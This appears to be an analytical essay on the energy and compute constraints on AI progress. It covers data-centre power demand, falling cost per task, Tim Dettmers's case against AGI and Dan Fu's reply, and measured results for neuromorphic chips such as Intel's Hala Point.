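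Extending current trends gives a much higher figure. Ostrovsky writes that US AI data centres alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. Epoch AI finds that such sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, so 100 gigawatts of capacity would consume 530 to 700 terawatt-hours a year. That is more than half of what the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. The figures differ mainly because the IEA allows for bottlenecks that a trend line leaves out. Grid connections are slow, orders for gas turbines rose 70 percent in 2025, and a shortage of memory for AI chips will probably last until at least the end of 2027.

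CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Ostrovsky is less worried, because power costs little compared with chips and a company that can afford the chips can probably pay for the power. Ho and colleagues' figures for the H100 imply that doubling the price of electricity would raise the five-year cost of owning and running a chip by only 9 percent. Companies can therefore afford to pay more for power that comes quickly. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

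Even well-funded developers have to wait for turbines to be built, though, and the IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant needs 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than its demand. Flexible demand could cover some of the shortfall. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that the American grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres partly shut down at peak times, cutting their yearly consumption by just 0.25 percent. Such shutdowns are hard to arrange during a training run. Shortages seem likely to delay many projects and push others towards places with spare power, but a complete halt looks unlikely on this evidence.

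### Why cheaper results haven't reduced demand

The electricity needed for a fixed level of ability is falling very fast. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a five- to tenfold annual drop. Earlier estimates varied even more because the rate depends on the test. One study found a 24.5-fold annual drop on the MATH 500 mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on a harder competition, AIME 2024.

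Prices also fall when companies compete or accept lower profits, so they aren't a direct measure of energy use. But the IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use now.

Even so, electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose 50 percent in 2025. If energy per task fell tenfold, the centres could have done 15 times as many of the old kinds of task. But people also moved to video generation, reasoning and agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. The big AI companies reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue as a year earlier.

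Falling costs do mean that a limit on power would not stop progress. Suppose the electricity available for training stopped growing tomorrow. Chips would still improve, by 40 percent a year on Epoch's trend, and algorithms threefold. Effective compute would then grow

1.4 × 3.0 = 4.2-fold a year

This growth is much slower than the recent 10.7-fold growth, but faster than the 3.6-fold growth that Cotra expected without any power limit. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because researchers need computation to find better algorithms, and a power shortage would limit their experiments too. At the three AI companies in Ostrovsky's comparison, final training runs account for less than a quarter of the spending on computation for research and development.

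### Dettmers's case against general AI

Tim Dettmers, who in 2015 put human-level AI at least a century away, made a new argument in December 2025. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers no longer relies on a count of the brain's operations. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can do everything people can, including physical work. His case against it runs roughly like this:

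1. Useful computing requires moving distant information together as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much cheaper but help less with movement. Large memory caches on a chip are slower than small ones made with the same technology, simply because they are further away.

2. AI chips have nearly stopped improving. He thinks their performance for the money peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that engineers can add only once, such as faster memory and 16-bit, 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Better ways of connecting chips in racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

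3. Steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better chips used to provide that growth at a manageable cost. Now companies have to pay for all of it, which leaves "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling".

4. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, is already close to the physical optimum, so a new design won't rescue them.

5. A superintelligent AI would face the same limits, so it could not improve itself very fast.

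Dettmers uses the brain only as an analogy. He writes that human intelligence has reached a physical limit because a pregnant woman's gut could not supply enough energy for larger brains, and that digital computing is approaching the same kind of limit. Even if he is right about pregnancy, that limit comes from how much food one body can digest, while the New Carlisle site can draw as much power as 52 million brains. The rest of his argument does not depend on the analogy and deserves a proper test.

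Dettmers's second step has good support. Nvidia's chips have gained only about 5 percent a year in 16-bit operations per joule since the H100, and most of the recent improvement came from using numbers with fewer bits. By the power formula, if chip efficiency had stopped improving in 2025, the training runs that Epoch AI forecast for 2030 would need 1.4^5, or 5.4, times as much power, 22 to 86 gigawatts instead of 4 to 16. If companies couldn't get the extra power, they would have to make the runs 5.4 times smaller, which would put them only about a year behind at the current growth in training computation. The financial effect would be larger, since each operation would also stop getting cheaper, and Dettmers is right to stress it.

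Dettmers's point about memory is more doubtful as a reason to expect a standstill. Chip makers have been improving memory and the links between chips. The figures in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* imply that each unit of arithmetic now supports about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. This is compatible with his view that such gains will continue until about 2027, but the gains are large, and he gives no calculation showing that they will end then.

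The argument is weakest in its third and fourth steps. Exponential growth has come from better algorithms as well as better chips, and algorithms have been improving about threefold a year. Most of that improvement happened while companies kept using transformers, so a design close to its physical optimum evidently leaves plenty of room for better training, data and software around the model.

Dettmers's own research includes an example of improving a model's performance without a better chip or a larger model. In 2024 he took a small open model with 8 billion parameters that could fix essentially none of the software bugs in a benchmark called SWE-bench. It kept miscopying the names of functions, so he added a search that matched each wrong name to the nearest real one, and the model's score rose to 7 percent. Making sure that it closed its commands properly raised the score to 14 percent.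 Further fixes of this kind raised it to 24 percent, almost level with the much more capable GPT-4o at 25 percent.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level chip software at the cloud company Together AI, published a reply the same month. As Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises it, Fu argues that AI developers are wasting most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs often reach only about 20 percent of the chips' rated speed, and inference often reaches less than 10 percent. He adds that current models were trained on old hardware, so they don't yet reflect the newest chips.

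Both points are sound, but the first adds less time than it seems to. Going from 20 percent of the rated speed to 100 percent would be a fivefold gain, equal to about one year of growth in training computation. The possible gain for inference is larger in theory, but much of the waste there comes from arithmetic units waiting for data, the problem Dettmers begins with, so better software can recover only part of it.

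A year later, his prediction about scaling looks doubtful, though it has another year to run. The largest AI site had the computing power of 370,000 H100s when he wrote and 760,000 by the end of May 2026, by Epoch AI's count, and Meta plans to have the equivalent of 3.7 million at one site by January 2028. He had also suggested that Google's Gemini might signal a plateau in AI progress, but models have improved quickly since then, though they still have gaps. When Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work in November 2026, none of them, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee.

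Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AGI. Dettmers includes physical work, so AI that writes software well wouldn't prove him wrong. He argues that data for training robots is too expensive to collect, which is a serious point. But he also argues that many unsolved robotics problems, such as sewing sleeves onto T-shirts, aren't worth solving, and that he would rather fold his own laundry. Those claims are about demand and don't show that a machine can't do the work. He does think AI is useful, and a month later he wrote that agents should produce more than 90 percent of code and text. When he and Fu debated their essays on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, they largely came to agree that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it.

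### What does the brain prove is possible?

The optimistic argument starts from the fact that a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A physical system can therefore do what people do on that much power, so physics doesn't make a power station necessary for human-level intelligence, although a careless reading of the Erasi equation might suggest that it does.

The brain shows that its level of efficiency is possible, but engineers can't tell from that alone how to build an equally efficient machine, how long it will take, or whether they can do it with materials that factories know how to work with. Unlike a data centre, a brain also grows for two decades, works at one speed, serves one person and can't be copied. A chip that matched its efficiency under those conditions might be useless for answering a billion questions a day.

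The size of the possible saving also depends on the task, and for finished work it is often modest. On professional work where GLM 5.2 matched the experts, it used about three times as much energy as their brains. If energy per task keeps falling tenfold a year, ordinary progress will close that gap in about six months, and the 13-fold gap for a day of work with coding agents in a little over a year. Optimists can predict savings like these without citing the brain, because AI companies have been achieving them without copying it.

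Learning is different because training a leading model takes far more energy than a person uses growing up, and people learn language from a small fraction of the words a model needs. Here the brain does prove that much better methods than current ones are possible. But it mainly demonstrates a better way to learn from little data, and a chip that imitates neurons doesn't automatically learn that way.

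### What have brain-like chips achieved?

Neuromorphic hardware imitates features of the brain, usually by placing memory beside computation and working only when a signal arrives. Intel's largest such system, Hala Point, went to Sandia National Laboratories in 2024. It has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel claims it can perform 15 trillion 8-bit operations per joule, about twice the rating of Nvidia's much newer Rubin.

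The workload behind that number matters a great deal. According to Intel's announcement, engineers fed random noise into a network from which they had removed nine-tenths of the connections, and only about a tenth of the neurons were active at a time. Intel rates the system at up to 20 quadrillion operations a second on ordinary neural networks, but at 380 trillion synaptic events a second. The first figure is 53 times the second, so it must consist mostly of operations that the chips skipped. Counting only the events gives

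3.8 × 10^14 ÷ 2,600 W ≈ 1.5 × 10^11 synaptic events per joule

This is 24 to 240 times fewer than Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain. Skipping needless work is a real saving if a network with so few active connections can do useful tasks as well as a dense one, but a test on random noise can't show whether it can.

Hala Point's memory bandwidth is more impressive. It can move 16 petabytes a second between memory and processors, about 1,300 times as much per watt as an H100. It thus reproduces the brain's main advantage over ordinary chips. But its memory capacity is small. Its 1,152 chips hold 128 billion synapses, or 128 gigabytes at 8 bits each, which would fit on two H100s. Matching even the low estimate of the brain's synapses, 10^14, would take about 780 Hala Points drawing up to 2 megawatts in total.

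Tests on real tasks show smaller gains than the headline ratings suggest:

| Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Language model on SpiNNaker2 (Nazeer and colleagues, 2023) | Conventional hardware handling one request at a time | Significant energy savings, with quality equal to an older type of network called an LSTM |
| Language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2 (Abreu and colleagues, 2025) | A transformer on a small GPU for portable devices | Up to 3 times faster, with half the energy |
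| Spiking image classifier (Yan and colleagues, 2024) | An optimised ordinary network, by calculation | 69 percent of the energy |

SpiNNaker2, developed in Dresden and Manchester, combines 152 small processors on a chip. Nazeer and colleagues were the first to run a language model on neuromorphic hardware, but they ran one request at a time. Ordinary AI chips waste the most energy when used this way, and data centres mostly avoid it by processing requests in batches. Abreu and colleagues also compared two different kinds of language model, so their twofold saving comes from the model as well as the chip.

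Yan and colleagues made the most careful comparison of the three. They objected that the common argument for spiking networks, that they save energy by replacing multiplications with additions, leaves out the energy used to fetch data. A spiking network also has to run for several time steps to produce one answer, and may fetch the same weights at each step. With six steps and a standard image classifier, they found that more than 93 percent of the neurons had to stay silent before the spiking version used less energy on most designs. They had to train the spiking network specifically to fire less before its energy use fell to 69 percent of the ordinary network's.

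The advantage is much larger for some tasks. In a 2021 survey of results on Intel's earlier Loihi chip, Mike Davies and colleagues found little or no benefit for conventional deep networks, but savings of orders of magnitude on some problems that suit networks with feedback loops, precise timing and sparse activity. Such a chip suits a sensor that has to detect rare events while running on a small battery.

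Toyoizumi and colleagues argued for brain-inspired design in *Current Biology* in 2026, and the general case for it is stronger than these language-model results alone would suggest. Engineers can borrow a principle without copying neurons. Many large language models already use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, a form of sparse activity, and chip makers keep trying to put memory closer to the circuits that do arithmetic. Learning from far fewer examples would be more valuable than either. The brain is good evidence that research in these directions could produce useful gains, but forecasters can't use it to estimate when those gains will come or how large they will be.

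### If a breakthrough came

If power were the only limit, a chip that was ten times as efficient and could train any model would let companies use ten times as much computation for training on the same electricity. Training computation already grows four- to fivefold a year, so this gain would equal about a year and a half of growth. A thousandfold improvement would equal four or five years. In either case, companies would first have to manufacture and install the new chips.

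Making machines more efficient would not necessarily reduce demand for power, since demand hasn't fallen so far even though the energy used per task has dropped tenfold each year. And where chips are the main expense, saving energy alone does little to lower the total cost.
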